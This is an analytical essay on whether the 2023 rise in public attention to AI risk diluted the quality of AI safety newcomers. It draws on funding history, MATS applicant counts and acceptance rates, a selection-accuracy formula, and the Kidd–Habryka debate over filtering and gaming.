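# Did the 2023 surge of public attention lower the quality of newcomers to AI safety?

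## The surge of 2023 and what "quality" means here

AI safety is the field of research and policy work that tries to keep advanced artificial intelligence from doing grave harm. Much of it concerns existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of a permanent loss of humanity's prospects. The field was tiny for roughly two decades. Then public attention to AI risk jumped between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and the end of 2023, and many more people began to work, train or campaign on the subject. Their arrival raised a worry about dilution, which means that the average skill, knowledge or judgement of a field's members falls because the field grows faster than it can select or teach them.

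### The field before ChatGPT

*Estimating the Current and Future Number of AI Safety Researchers* (September 2022) put the field at about 300 full-time technical researchers and 100 people in non-technical work such as policy. It counted staff at each organisation using team pages, LinkedIn and conversations with employees. The largest group on the list had 25 people. The range for technical researchers was 99 to 558, and readers objected that several of the policy institutes had only two or three people working on AI risk. The careers charity 80,000 Hours gave 300 for the whole field until 19 December 2022, when it raised its figure. *New 80,000 Hours estimate of the number of people working on reducing AI risk* explains that the change reflected a better estimate rather than an influx of people. Plotting the two figures together would therefore show a false jump in the month after ChatGPT's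 release.

Most of these people came from two overlapping communities, effective altruism and the rationalists. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to work out where money and careers do the most good. The rationalists are an online community, centred on the forum LessWrong, interested in sound reasoning and AI. Ahmed and colleagues (2024) argue in *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* that the two had merged with neighbouring groups into one community, sustained by forums, career advice, forecasting, research papers and prize competitions. The paper opens with an imagined computer science student who joins a campus group, reads the books, follows the forums and ends up building language models at a technology company.

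University departments offered few other ways in. David Krueger, an AI professor in Montreal, says in Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* that until quite recently most academics dismissed the subject as "very fringe". (Transformer's main funder is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, which is also the largest funder of the field Transformer covers.) The community was small and checked people by reputation. Alex Altair, an independent researcher who had been vetting applicants for his own team, told Transformer that hiring someone he already knows is "just so much easier" than assessing a stranger. After 2022 far more applicants were strangers. Assessors may well be less impressed by applicants they know less about, whatever the applicants' ability, and this could affect later testimony about newcomers.

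### Six months of events

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022 and GPT-4, a much stronger model, on 14 March 2023. Eight days later the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks, published an open letter to ask AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. On 30 May the Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it, as did Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited scientists in the field. In November the British government hosted other governments at Bletchley Park to discuss the risks of AI.

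Efforts to bring more people in began before the 2023 surge. According to Claire Zabel's *Update from Open Philanthropy's Longtermist EA Movement-Building team* (2022), Open Philanthropy already had a team in March 2022 whose goal was to increase the number of people motivated and well placed to work on "longtermist" projects, those aimed at humanity's long-run future.

### The money went as the people came

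Nineteen days before ChatGPT appeared, the cryptocurrency exchange FTX filed for bankruptcy. Its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, had been funding effective altruist projects on a large scale, in part through the FTX Future Fund. The fund opened in February 2022 and, according to the Effective Altruism Forum wiki's entry *Future Fund*, planned to give away between $100 million and $1 billion that year. On 10 November the team that ran the fund, including Beckstead and Aschenbrenner, resigned and warned that it would probably fail to honour many grants it had promised.

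Stephen McAleese's *An overview of the AI safety funding situation* (2023) estimates that the Future Fund gave AI safety about $32 million between February and August 2022. In all of 2022, Open Philanthropy gave about $73 million, the Survival and Flourishing Fund $7 million and the Long-Term Future Fund $5 million. On those figures, the Future Fund, which no longer existed by December, gave a little over a quarter of the four funds' total. McAleese warns that the $32 million may be too high, since some of the grants may never have reached anyone.

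The remaining funders became stricter. In *Some comments on recent FTX-related events* (2022), Open Philanthropy announced that it would raise its bar for funding and pause most new longtermist commitments for about a month. Its assets had also fallen with the stock market and more projects were seeking money, so it would probably have become somewhat stricter anyway.

The most useful numbers come from the Long-Term Future Fund, which makes small grants to individuals, often for training or a change of career. *April 2023*, the fund's payout report (Bergal, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), gives an average of 35 applications a month in late 2021, 69 in 2022 and 90 in the first part of 2023. ChatGPT was available for only one month of 2022, so nearly all of the rise from late 2021 to 2022 had another cause. The fund raised its bar for funding at the end of 2022, and Asya Bergal, its chair, calculated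 that the new bar would have excluded 28% of the grants it had made earlier that year.

This makes before-and-after comparisons hard to interpret. If a funder rejected a larger share of applicants in 2023 than in 2022, the applicants may have been weaker, or similar applicants may have faced a higher bar. People who won grants in 2023 could also look better than those who won in 2022 simply because the funder had stopped backing marginal cases, even while the applicant pool got worse. And projects that had lost FTX money had to apply elsewhere, so experienced people were applying alongside beginners.

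Career outcomes have a similar problem, because they depend partly on how much funding is available. *Observations on the funding landscape of EA and AI safety* (2023) reports signs that the field was more short of money than in previous years, but with only low to medium confidence in the general claim. For example, the researcher John Wentworth said in July 2023, based mostly on word of mouth, that alignment funders used to lack good projects but now lacked cash. If funding was tighter, someone who finished a training programme in 2023 was less likely to get a grant than an equally able person a year earlier. The comparison is also skewed because FTX money made it unusually easy to get funded in 2022.

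### Routes in

A reading course is a common first step into AI safety research. BlueDot Impact, the non-profit that runs the most widely taken ones, started in August 2022. It says its courses take about five hours a week for two to three months, with participants working through a curriculum in small groups led by a facilitator. By its own count, more than 2,000 people had completed its AI safety courses by about the start of 2024. It passes promising graduates to recruiters. At the start of 2023 it did no advertising and relied on word of mouth. It also kept no reliable record of who attended or did the reading, which limits what anyone can learn about participants from before the surge.

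Some graduates then apply for a fellowship. MATS, a selective fellowship in Berkeley and London, pairs early-career researchers with mentors. Its first full-scale cohort, in summer 2022, had 31 fellows and seven mentors and, according to MATS, ran for five weeks online and eight in Berkeley. By 2026, applicants filled in a general form and then went through some mix of coding tests, work tests and interviews, depending on the kind of research. Fellows who do well can apply for six more months of funding, and about 80% of those who apply get it. *Math for AI safety* (2026), an invitation to working mathematicians, still points beginners to MATS and a programme named SPAR for a first project with a mentor. After a fellowship, people go on to a job at an AI company or a non-profit, a grant for independent work, or a doctorate.

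Many people skip these steps. McAleese calls a job at an organisation the most straightforward way into the field, and academic research is another. An experienced engineer who moves straight onto a company's safety team may not appear in the records of BlueDot or MATS, so those records miss some of the strongest newcomers and perhaps some of the weakest.

Campaign groups such as PauseAI, which appeared in 2023, don't require volunteers to take a course, pass an entrance test or have a research mentor. Non-technical work, which covers policy and governance as well as advocacy, grew faster from around 2023, according to *AI safety field growth analysis 2025* (2025). Weak campaigners could damage the field's reputation without lowering the standard of its research, so judging the quality of campaigners and researchers requires separate evidence.

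### Four things people mean by quality

Technical skill is the ability to do the work, such as writing code, running experiments, proving theorems, or drafting rules that a regulator could apply. Tests can detect it fairly quickly, so selection processes rely on it.

Understanding the case for existential risk here means being able to set out the argument that advanced AI might cause a catastrophe, say where it is weakest, and see which research bears on it. It doesn't require agreeing with the argument. An assessor who mistakes doubt for ignorance will mark down a well-read sceptic and pass a newcomer who has only learned the right phrases.

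Research taste is judgement about which questions are worth studying and which results matter. It is distinct from skill, even among established researchers. In the report by Bergal and colleagues, the fund manager Oliver Habryka explains a $220,000 grant to the researcher Alexander Turner. Habryka strongly disagreed with the directions Turner had chosen for most of his career, but thought the work itself was of high quality and counted the grants to him among the best the fund had made in recent years. He added that Turner had got more out of one approach than Habryka had expected, and that work which shows a funder to be partly wrong deserves support. So a low rating for taste may reflect the assessor's own views about which directions are promising, and later results can show that the rating was wrong.

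The fourth meaning is commitment, the willingness to keep working on the problem when other work is better paid, more prestigious or more fashionable. It can barely be judged from an application form, and only roughly from the years of career that follow, since people also leave because their funding runs out.

Ruth, an invented applicant, has spent eight years building recommendation systems at a shopping company. In June 2023 she reads the one-sentence statement, gives notice, and applies to a fellowship at a third of her old salary. She finishes the coding test faster than anyone else that month. When asked why an AI system might resist being switched off, she talks about films. Her proposed project would carefully measure whether chatbots are politer in the morning. Ruth is high on skill and apparently on commitment, but low on understanding and taste. A programme that ranks people by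 coding test would rate her the best applicant of the year, while a forum moderator might reject her first post, and both could be right. Two months of reading might fix her grasp of the argument, but taste probably takes longer to develop and may need a mentor.

### Whose quality

People in this dispute also switch between three quantities: the quality of the average newcomer, the quality of the average person a programme admits, and the number of excellent people in the field. These can move in opposite directions. Suppose a programme has 30 places and 200 applicants, of whom 20 are excellent, and suppose (unrealistically) that it can identify every excellent applicant. It admits all 20, so two-thirds of its intake is excellent. A year later, 1,000 people apply and 60 of them are excellent. The excellent share of applicants has dropped from 10% to 6%, but the programme can now fill all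 30 places with excellent people. If it expands to 120 places instead, only half its intake is excellent, but it trains three times as many excellent people as the year before.

*Estimating the Current and Future Number of AI Safety Researchers* contains a simple model of the third quantity. It uses Lotka's law, an old regularity about scientific output, under which the number of people who publish X pieces equals the number who publish one, divided by X raised to some power. For six months of posts on the Alignment Forum, a site for technical AI safety work, the best-fitting power was 2.3. With about 80 people posting once, the model predicts that about 16 post twice and six post three times. If the first number doubles, so do the others, so growth adds prolific and unprolific researchers in the same proportions as before and the average stays the same. But this holds only if the power stays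 at 2.3 as the field grows, which requires newcomers to resemble the people already there, and that is the point in dispute. The model also measures only the number of posts, and a prolific author may write poor ones.

Different people care about different quantities. Someone who reads every new post on a forum is affected by the quality of the average newcomer, while a mentor with a few hours a week cares about the average person admitted. A funder who believes that a few exceptional researchers produce most of the progress will care mainly about the number of excellent people, and may accept a much worse average to get more of them.

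## Why rapid growth might lower quality, and why it might not

People worried about dilution before the 2023 surge. A memo circulated in 2022 opposed "mass movement building" in AI safety because it would dilute the quality of the field. The memo doesn't seem to be public, and outsiders know of it through Ryan Kidd, who helps run MATS and disagrees with its conclusion. In *AI safety undervalues founders*, Kidd (2025) calls the memo influential and mentions it alongside grantmakers who held back the growth of young organisations, sometimes deliberately. He doesn't name its author or repeat its reasoning, so the detailed case for worry has to come from people who argued it in public.

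Some critics objected to recruiters' targets. In *Please help me sense-check my assumptions*, Slattery (March 2023) asked readers to criticise his plans for helping the field grow. Yonatan Cale replied that a target such as "increased contributors" is how this kind of work accidentally does more harm than good. A recruiter whose target is the number of recruits has a reason to pursue whoever is easiest to recruit. Slattery thought the critics had unsupervised recruitment in mind, whereas some of what he meant by movement building, such as better coordination, involved no recruitment.

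### More learners than teachers

A commenter under Kidd's 2025 post made a broader argument, known as "Eternal September". The phrase comes from Usenet, an early network of online discussion groups. Each September, new students got access through their universities, and the regulars spent some weeks teaching them how things worked. From 1993, commercial providers brought in new users all year round, and the regulars never caught up. Applied to AI safety, the argument is that newcomers have time to absorb what the field knows and pass it on only if the field grows slower than a certain rate.

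The commenter doesn't give the rate, but simple arithmetic gives a rough estimate. Suppose a newcomer needs a year to learn enough to teach others, and nobody leaves. In a field that grows by 25% a year, which is Kidd's figure for the growth in "deployed research talent", one person in five is still learning. If the field doubles every year, half are. So learners outnumber teachers once the field more than doubles in the time it takes to train someone. By Kidd's account, the leading AI companies reached or passed that point, growing two- to threefold a year, and seemed unconcerned about dilution. The limit also depends on how many learners one teacher can handle. If each can take five, the field can grow sixfold in a year before it runs short of teachers.

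How many newcomers a teacher can handle probably varies with the subject. *Parallelizing AI alignment research* (Kidd, 2023) argued for more teams working in parallel on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend. Kidd noted that machine learning bootcamps can run at scale because tutors are plentiful. The bottleneck was people who can choose a problem and lead a team, and he thought good mentorship was the best way to produce them, because mentors know a lot that is hard to learn any other way. He also wrote that most alignment research has little "ground truth" compared with ordinary science, which makes it harder for a beginner working alone to discover that a project is pointless. If he is right, fast growth is more likely to weaken the field's understanding and research taste than its coding skill. He was arguing for faster growth, so he had no obvious motive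 to exaggerate the difficulty.

The Eternal September commenter also worried about local groups. People develop partly by talking to good peers, and much of this happens before they apply to anything selective. If a university group of ten keen readers grows to forty, most of whom haven't done the reading, the original ten may learn less. A fellowship with excellent admissions can't repair that, because the harm happens earlier. The commenter also suspected that a few people produce most of the value in AI safety research, and that a high concentration of talent attracts such people more than a large field does. The commenter offered no evidence for any of this. The peer effect seems plausible to me, but its size is unknown.

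### Applicants who learn the test

Oliver Habryka doesn't think selective programmes can protect the field from a drop in quality. He is the fund manager who defended the Turner grant, and he also runs Lightcone Infrastructure, the organisation behind LessWrong, and has spent years deciding who gets access to things. In his reply to Kidd, he argued that people whom the filters turn away will become adversarial because they aren't getting the resources they think they deserve, and that nearly every sign of talent then becomes less informative. In the worst case, he wrote, capable groups actively try to worsen the field's judgement so that they can get in. He compared this to elite universities, where a growing number of people inside the system pressed for lower admission standards and easier grades.

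Habryka linked this to the market for lemons, which George Akerlof described in 1970. *Paranoia* (Habryka, 2025) sets out the steps. Buyers of used cars can't tell sound cars from defective ones ("lemons"), so they offer a price that reflects the average car. Some owners of sound cars won't sell at that price, so the average car on sale gets worse, offers fall again, and more sound cars leave the market. In the extreme case, only lemons are left. Buyers can normally prevent this by paying a mechanic to inspect the car, but that doesn't work when the people selling lemons also own the inspection business.

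In admissions, the applicant is in the seller's position and knows more about their own ability and motives than the assessor does. References, earlier courses, published posts and test scores help the assessor judge the applicant, as a mechanic's inspection helps someone buying a used car. If applicants learn to obtain all of these without having the ability they are meant to show, the assessor will trust each one less and ask for more. A strong engineer with a good job may then decide that applying isn't worth the trouble.

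The model applies less straightforwardly to grants and programme applications than Habryka says. A fellowship doesn't cut its stipend when the average applicant gets worse, so the falling price that drives good sellers out of a car market is mostly missing. That leaves only the tedium of proving oneself, and perhaps some loss of prestige, to drive good applicants away. But gaming the selection process can make it less accurate even if good applicants don't leave. Gaming doesn't require bad faith either, since it is sensible to practise for a coding test.

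There is less evidence that people who are rejected late become hostile. Habryka (2025), in *Tell people as early as possible it's not going to work out*, claims that a community's most intense enemies tend to be former members who invested a great deal before being asked to leave. He therefore wants groups to turn people away early. In a field with several stages of entry, people can work for months before being rejected. His evidence is four former members of the rationalist community, plus some cases he calls less clear, and he doesn't describe any of them as a rejected applicant to a training programme. Commenters also doubted that anyone can spot bad fits early, and Habryka replied that it is usually obvious. One commenter then looked through the early posts of users whom LessWrong had banned and usually found little to suggest they would be bad fits.

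Kidd replied that MATS had raised its bar with every programme for four years, and that he hadn't felt much pressure from rejected applicants to lower it. He allowed that the pressure might come later, or might affect the field as a whole. When he pointed to the falling acceptance rate, Habryka replied that he would expect the rate to fall if his own argument were right. He argued that when more people compete for each place, they put more effort into looking good, and by Goodhart's law a measure loses its value once people aim at it. Habryka is right that the acceptance rate can't settle this, but that also means it doesn't favour his view over the view that a larger crowd of applicants is harmless.

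Another person in the thread, who also works on growing the field, noted that investment banks, consultancies and trading firms attract crowds of ambitious applicants and still seem to do fine, but added that AI safety often has worse feedback. A research group may wait years to learn whether a line of work mattered, whereas a trading firm can see whether a new hire makes money, so someone who is good at seeming useful can do well in research in the meantime.

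### What MATS and Kidd replied

Kidd (2023) responded to criticism like the memo's in *How MATS addresses “mass movement building” concerns*, published on 4 May 2023, but did not mention the memo. Critics had said that training programmes produced more would-be researchers than there were jobs, sent talent into making AI more powerful, and filled the field with naive or overly deferential views. Kidd called these concerns real and important.

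On jobs, he replied that some former fellows had founded teams that were hiring, and that he expected more funders and organisations to appear. On making AI more powerful, he said that most fellows were already graduate students in technical subjects who would have gone into AI anyway. He also judged that one more typical fellow working on safety was worth five to ten typical researchers working to make AI more capable. That ratio is a guess, and much of his answer depends on it.

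His answer on naive views relied on barriers to entry. MATS paid much less than an industry internship, and its application form required applicants to engage seriously with questions about AI safety. It also expected them to know what an introductory course teaches. One month into the in-person phase, each fellow had to submit a plan naming the danger they were working on and explaining how their project would reduce it. MATS also told fellows to "download but don't defer", meaning they should learn a mentor's picture of the problem without simply adopting it.

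Low pay filters out people who mainly want money, because they have better options, and it does so even when the assessor can't judge anyone's motives. The filter weakens if a fellowship becomes a good route to a highly paid job, because a summer on a low stipend is then worthwhile for an ambitious person who doesn't care much about the risks from AI.

Under the same post, MATS said it had advertised more widely for summer 2023, with a Twitter post and a mention on Rob Miles's YouTube and TikTok channels. It expected "some lowering of average applicant quality as a result", although it hadn't yet seen a massive influx from those sources. MATS and its critics therefore made the same prediction about the applicant pool. MATS also agreed that rapid growth was risky, and said slower and more careful research would be wiser if advanced AI were a long way off. Part of the dispute is therefore about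 how soon dangerous AI will arrive, which data about newcomers can't resolve.

By November 2025 Kidd conceded less. He wrote of dilution, "I confess that I don't really understand this concern," though he labelled the post a set of hot takes and declared his interest as someone who founds and builds such organisations. He argued that if outreach attracts many weak candidates, funders and second-stage programmes can keep their standards high. Forums can moderate more strictly or change how much votes affect what readers see. As a last resort, funders can slow the field by giving out less money. All but the last of these remedies need people who can tell good work from bad, an ability Habryka expects to decay. They also take money and skilled people's time, as the Eternal September commenter pointed out, and a good candidate is easier to miss among many applicants.

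Kidd also argued that growth might not lower average quality. Most smart people don't work on AI safety, and until recently academics found it hard to recognise the subject as a respectable field. I find this persuasive up to a point. The field had a few hundred people, drawn largely from two overlapping communities, so it can't have included most of those who would be good at the work. But this only shows that able outsiders exist. Publicity might attract them, or it might attract people who are mainly frightened or looking for the next big thing, and we can only find out which happened from evidence about who actually came.

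His last argument was that growth will increase the field's net impact even if the average falls. If 400 people each do one unit of useful work and the field grows to 1,200 people who average 0.6 units, the total rises from 400 to 720. This gain is real if weak contributors do nothing worse than waste their own time. If they use up scarce mentoring or do harm, the average has to include those losses and could be much lower than 0.6.

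Growth could do harm. One commenter helped recruit for MIRI, an early AI safety research institute, at workshops between 2018 and 2020. The commenter's clearest effect on a participant was that the person left a job outside machine learning some months later to work on capabilities at OpenAI. The commenter still guessed that the workshops did more good than harm. Kidd accepted that growth will lead some people into counterproductive work, but thought the field had to grow to have a chance of solving alignment in time.

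### A formula for both sides

Suppose a programme scores all its applicants and admits people from the top down until it is full. Then:

average quality of those admitted = pool average + selection accuracy × selection intensity

The pool is everyone who applied. The formula measures quality in standard deviations of the pool. If quality follows a bell curve, about two-thirds of applicants fall within one standard deviation of the average. Selection accuracy is the correlation between an applicant's score and their true quality, from 0 for a useless score to 1 for a perfect one.

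Selection intensity is the gap between the average score of the people admitted and the average score of all applicants, in standard deviations. If scores follow a bell curve, it depends only on the share admitted. It is zero for a programme that takes everyone, about 1.55 for one that takes the top 15%, and about 2.02 for one that takes the top 5.5%. The intensity equals the height of the standard bell curve at the cut-off divided by the share admitted. For 15%, the cut-off is 1.04 standard deviations above the average and the curve's height there is 0.233, so the intensity is 0.233 / 0.15 ≈ 1.55.

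Accuracy matters because a high score reflects both ability and luck. If accuracy is 0.5, people who score two standard deviations above average will, on average, be only one standard deviation above average in ability.

The table gives three cases, and the first is the programme before a surge. The accuracies are invented, and the comparison assumes that quality varies by the same amount in both pools.

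| Share admitted | Selection accuracy | Selection intensity | Gain over the pool average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 0.5 | 1.55 | 0.78 |
| 5.5% | 0.5 | 2.02 | 1.01 |
| 5.5% | 0.35 | 2.02 | 0.71 |

If accuracy stays at 0.5, cutting the share admitted by almost two-thirds raises the gain from 0.78 to 1.01 standard deviations. The pool's average can then fall by 0.23 standard deviations before the people admitted are any worse than their predecessors. This is Kidd's argument about filtering, and the margin is useful but fairly small.

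If gaming reduces accuracy to 0.35, the gain is 0.71, and the people admitted are slightly worse than before, even though the pool is no worse and admission is nearly three times as hard. This is the outcome Habryka fears. With an unchanged pool, it happens if accuracy falls below about 0.38, a drop of roughly a quarter. If the pool has also got worse, a smaller drop is enough.

The assumption that the old and new pools have equal spread is convenient but could easily be wrong, because a surge might bring in both more very strong people and more very weak ones. If the new pool's spread were 20% wider, the gain of 1.01 would become 1.21 on the old scale, which would support Kidd's position.

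The effect of growth also depends on which kind of quality is meant. Imagine a programme whose scores track coding skill with an accuracy of 0.5 but understanding of existential risk with an accuracy of only 0.1. For understanding, lowering the acceptance rate from 15% to 5.5% raises the gain from selection from about 0.16 to 0.20. A fall of 0.05 in the pool's average understanding would cancel that increase. Such a programme could admit people each year who were better at programming but understood the risks less. Two observers could then disagree sharply about whether its fellows were improving, as Kidd and Habryka do about MATS.

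The formula does not include the time that filtering takes. A programme with 60 places admits 15% of applicants if 400 apply and 5.5% if about 1,090 apply. At half an hour per application, reading them takes 200 hours in the first case and 545 in the second. If the assessors still have only 200 hours, they can spend 11 minutes on each application, and their accuracy will probably drop even if no one games the process. If the assessors are researchers and they find the extra hours, they will have less time for research and mentoring.

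An acceptance rate gives only the selection intensity. Judging whether the people admitted after ChatGPT were better or worse also requires the applicant pool's average quality before and after, on the same scale, and the accuracy of selection in both periods. Judging whether the growth was worth it requires knowing how many hours people spent on filtering, and who those people were. Accuracy is especially hard to measure because programmes usually see how people perform only if they admitted them. Those people all scored highly, so their scores differ little and predict little. If a programme admits 5.5% of applicants and its scores have a correlation of 0.5 with performance across all applicants, the correlation among its fellows would be only about 0.2, and the programme could easily conclude that its admissions process barely worked.

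## How many people applied, and when

Applications to MATS have grown greatly since 2022, but the timing of the growth doesn't closely match the surge of public attention in 2023. Part of the growth comes from changes in what counts as an application.

### MATS, cohort by cohort

All the figures below come from MATS staff or records. Rocket, Gil and colleagues reported on summer 2023, and *MATS Winter 2023-24 Retrospective*, by Rocket, Vaughan and colleagues, covers the next cohort. Ryan Kidd gave acceptance rates for summer 2022 and summer 2025 in the comments under *AI safety undervalues founders*, while arguing that MATS's fellows were getting better. Most of the later counts come from an unsigned set of analyses from May 2026, including MATS's *How has the applicant pool changed across cohorts?*. These analyses were meant to help redesign admissions, so MATS had little reason to make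 the programme look good in them, but they contain small errors.

| Cohort | Applicants | Who counts as an applicant | Places | Acceptance rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summer 2022 | about 94 | unclear | 31 | 33% |
| Summer 2023 | 461 | all applicants | 69 | 15% |
| Winter 2023–24 | 429 | all applicants | 63 | 15% |
| Summer 2024 | 1,184 | "completed" applications | about 95 | about 8% |
| Winter 2025 | 878 | "completed" applications | about 76 | about 9% |
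| Summer 2025 | about 2,280 | everyone at the first stage | 98 | 4.3% |
| Summer 2025 | 1,454 | those who finished every stage | 98 | about 7% |
| Winter 2026 | 1,296 | "completed" applications | at least 117 offers | at least 9% |
| Summer 2026 | 2,203 | probably everyone at the first stage | 126 offers | 5.7% |

Some of these numbers are estimates. The total for summer 2022 is 31 fellows divided by Kidd's 33%. In summer 2023, 69 people started the training phase and 60 went on to the main research phase. For summer 2024 and winter 2025, the number of places is the number of mentor evaluations in MATS's *Has selection quality improved across cohorts?*. The same analysis has 106 evaluations for summer 2025, whereas MATS reports 98 fellows, so these estimates could be off by about a tenth. The winter 2026 figure is a minimum because MATS's *Does the CodeSignal paradox replicate across cohorts?*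 counts offers only among the 924 applicants who had a coding-test score.

The table leaves out winter 2022–23 for lack of an applicant count. It also omits the latest cohort, which began on 28 September, because MATS's *Autumn 2026* doesn't give the number of applicants or places.

### First forms and finished applications

MATS has long asked applicants to fill out more than one form, and many drop out along the way. For summer 2025, Kidd gave an acceptance rate of 4.3% for everyone who applied at the first stage, which implies about 2,280 people, and roughly 7% for those who completed all stages. The 98 fellows were 6.7% of the 1,454 "completed" applications, so "completed" almost certainly meant finishing every stage that year.

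"Completed" probably meant something else in summer 2026, when MATS first reviewed applications centrally. MATS's *How many applicants made it to each stage?* starts with 2,203 applicants, of whom only 804 went on to apply to particular mentors. The companion analysis labels nearly the same group "completed" (2,210, including seven duplicates). These look like first-stage applicants, so they should be compared with the 2,280 of summer 2025. On that basis, applications didn't grow in the latest year, and the acceptance rate rose from 4.3% to 5.7%. Part of that rise comes from counting offers in 2026 but fellows in 2025. With the 120 places that MATS planned for summer 2026, the rate would be 5.4%.

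Comparing 2,203 with 1,454 would instead give growth of 52%. The same mismatch exaggerates how much harder it has become to get in since 2023. About 64% of first-stage applicants in summer 2025 finished the application. If the same share of summer 2026 applicants would have finished a staged application, the acceptance rate among finishers was about 9%. A 9% rate gives a selection intensity of about 1.8 in the selection formula, compared with 2.0 for a 5.7% rate.

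### Did numbers jump in 2023?

People applied to the summer 2023 MATS program after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4 and the open letter calling for a pause. When Kidd published *How MATS addresses “mass movement building” concerns* on 4 May, applications were still open and MATS had seen no massive influx from its wider advertising. Successful applicants began training on 5 June, so nearly all of them must have applied before the extinction statement of 30 May.

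The 461 applicants were still about five times the estimated number for summer 2022. That could be an effect of ChatGPT, but summer 2022 was also the first round with open applications, and a new programme can grow fivefold just by becoming better known. The missing winter figure would help show how much of the rise came before ChatGPT. Interest was already growing elsewhere, with applications to the Long-Term Future Fund roughly doubling between late 2021 and 2022.

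Winter 2023–24 is a better test because its applicants had almost certainly seen the extinction statement and the press coverage that followed. MATS received 429 applications, 7% fewer than in the summer. This number might understate interest for several reasons. MATS had cut its stipend by a quarter, and its staff heard of one person who stayed away because of it. Later winter cohorts also drew fewer applicants than the summer cohorts before them. And Constellation, an AI safety office in Berkeley, was running its own fellowship, Astra, at the same time. But the combined effect would have to be large to offset a surge in new applicants.

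The clearest jump came in spring 2024, when MATS received 1,184 applications for its summer cohort, 2.6 times as many as a year earlier. It accepted applications until 7 April, about sixteen months after ChatGPT's release. However, the application process seems to have changed at about the same time. *My experience applying to MATS 6.0* describes a quick initial form, followed weeks later by questions from mentors. In 2023, MATS had acknowledged that its demanding questions discouraged some promising people from applying.

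If all 1,184 applicants finished every stage, as the 1,454 did a year later, most of the increase is probably real, although an easy first step may have attracted people who would not otherwise have started. If the figure includes people who filled in only the first form, and 64% of the 1,184 finished every stage, the comparable number is about 755, which is still 1.6 times the 2023 total.

The delay doesn't rule out the 2023 surge as a cause. Someone who first took AI risk seriously in May 2023 might have waited for a reading course, spent two or three months on it, tried a small project and applied the next spring. But a single wave of attention would probably produce a peak and then a decline. Applications instead rose again in summer 2025 and were 48% higher in winter 2026 than in winter 2025, so something besides the events of 2023 was bringing people in.

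### Growth of 1.8 times a year

In November 2025, Kidd's *AI safety undervalues founders* put the growth in fellow applications at 1.8 times a year, without explaining the calculation. The records up to then support that figure. Applicants rose from 461 in summer 2023 to 1,454 in summer 2025, or 1.78 times a year. Adding each summer cohort to the following winter's gives 890, then 2,062, then 2,750 applications, an average growth of 1.76 times a year. Growth slowed, though, from 2.3 times between the first two totals to 1.3 times between the last two.

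The number of cohorts has little to do with this, because MATS ran two a year throughout. It will affect later totals, since MATS moved to three a year with the autumn 2026 cohort. If each cohort drew as many applicants as before, a third cohort would raise the annual total by half. If each drew 1.2 times as many, the total would grow 1.8 times. Summer 2026 applications grew by less than 1.2 times on the first-stage count, so Kidd's figure describes 2023 to 2025 fairly well but not the period after.

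### Stipends and jobs at AI companies

Higher pay doesn't explain the rise. MATS fellows could get $40 an hour in summer 2023 and $30 the following winter, after former fellows said in a survey that they would have come for less. For summer 2026, MATS offered $15,000 for twelve weeks, or about $31 an hour for a 40-hour week. MATS is offering $6,400 a month for winter 2027, which only restores the summer 2023 rate before adjusting for inflation.

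Jobs are a more plausible explanation. Oliver Habryka argued in a comment on Kidd's post that a programme that leads to machine learning jobs in industry will attract the most applicants, because those jobs are among the best paid and most prestigious anywhere. In 2023, MATS had worried that access to scientists at the leading companies would attract researchers who cared little about existential risk. By 2026, it was telling applicants that fellows in one large stream, whose mentors came from Anthropic, Redwood Research, OpenAI and elsewhere, often found long-term work at organisations like these.

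In summer 2026, 76% of applicants chose the empirical track, which is closest to the experimental work those companies do. That fits Habryka's account, but applicants may have chosen the track because it had the most places. People who chose it received 107 of the 126 offers, though some of them may have got in through another track, since applicants could choose several. Even a clear link to company hiring wouldn't show that the newer applicants were less committed, because someone can want a job at Anthropic and also worry about extinction.

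### Places and mentors

MATS had 123 fellows across summer 2023 and winter 2023–24, and roughly 190 across summer 2025 and winter 2026. The number of fellows grew about 25% a year, far more slowly than the number of applications. Money was one limit, as MATS couldn't afford as many fellows as its mentors wanted in either of the 2023 cohorts. Rocket and colleagues calculated that savings from the lower stipend paid for about 18 extra places in winter 2023–24. Without those places, the same applicants would have faced an acceptance rate nearer 10% than 15%.

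The number of mentors at MATS grew much faster than the number of fellows. There were seven mentors for 31 fellows in summer 2022, 15 for 60 a year later, 57 for 98 in summer 2025, and a planned 100 for 120 in summer 2026. Fellows per mentor therefore fell from 4.4 to a planned 1.2, the opposite of the teacher shortage that the Eternal September argument would lead us to expect in a fast-growing field. Mentors can share fellows, and some give only an hour a week, so teaching time may have grown less than the ratio suggests. Still, MATS turned away most would-be mentors for winter 2026, accepting 27% of them, after accepting all of them in summer 2022.

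Less selective programmes also took in many people. SPAR, which is remote, part-time and unpaid, accepted about 300 people in its latest batch as of November 2025, roughly three times as many as MATS. Kidd, who gave that figure, would bet that the average SPAR participant has much less research impact than the average MATS fellow. BlueDot's total of more than 2,000 people by early 2024 counts those who completed a course, so it can't be compared with other programmes' application numbers. Testing the timing across the field would require yearly applicant counts from these programmes and others, such as ARENA, LASR Labs and the Anthropic Fellows Program, because a trend at MATS alone may partly reflect its own rising reputation.

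### Jobs

Stephen McAleese estimated that about 400 people worked full time on AI safety in 2022 and about 1,100 in 2025. The number of technical researchers grew from 300 to 600 (26% a year), and the number of people in policy, advocacy and other non-technical work grew from 100 to 500 (71% a year). For the 2025 estimate, he listed organisations he found through web searches and an AI research tool, visited their websites, and estimated how many staff at each worked on safety. This gave 620 people at 68 active technical organisations and 489 at 45 non-technical ones.

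Readers found both undercounting and overcounting. One pointed out that the count leaves out academics and others who do safety work at organisations that don't call themselves AI safety organisations, so the total is probably too low. A researcher at the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence said that perhaps a quarter of the 25 people counted there worked on the relevant risks. The technical list also includes Apart Research twice, once with ten staff and once with 40. The totals are good enough to show that the field grew a lot, but not precise enough for a small difference between two growth rates to mean much.

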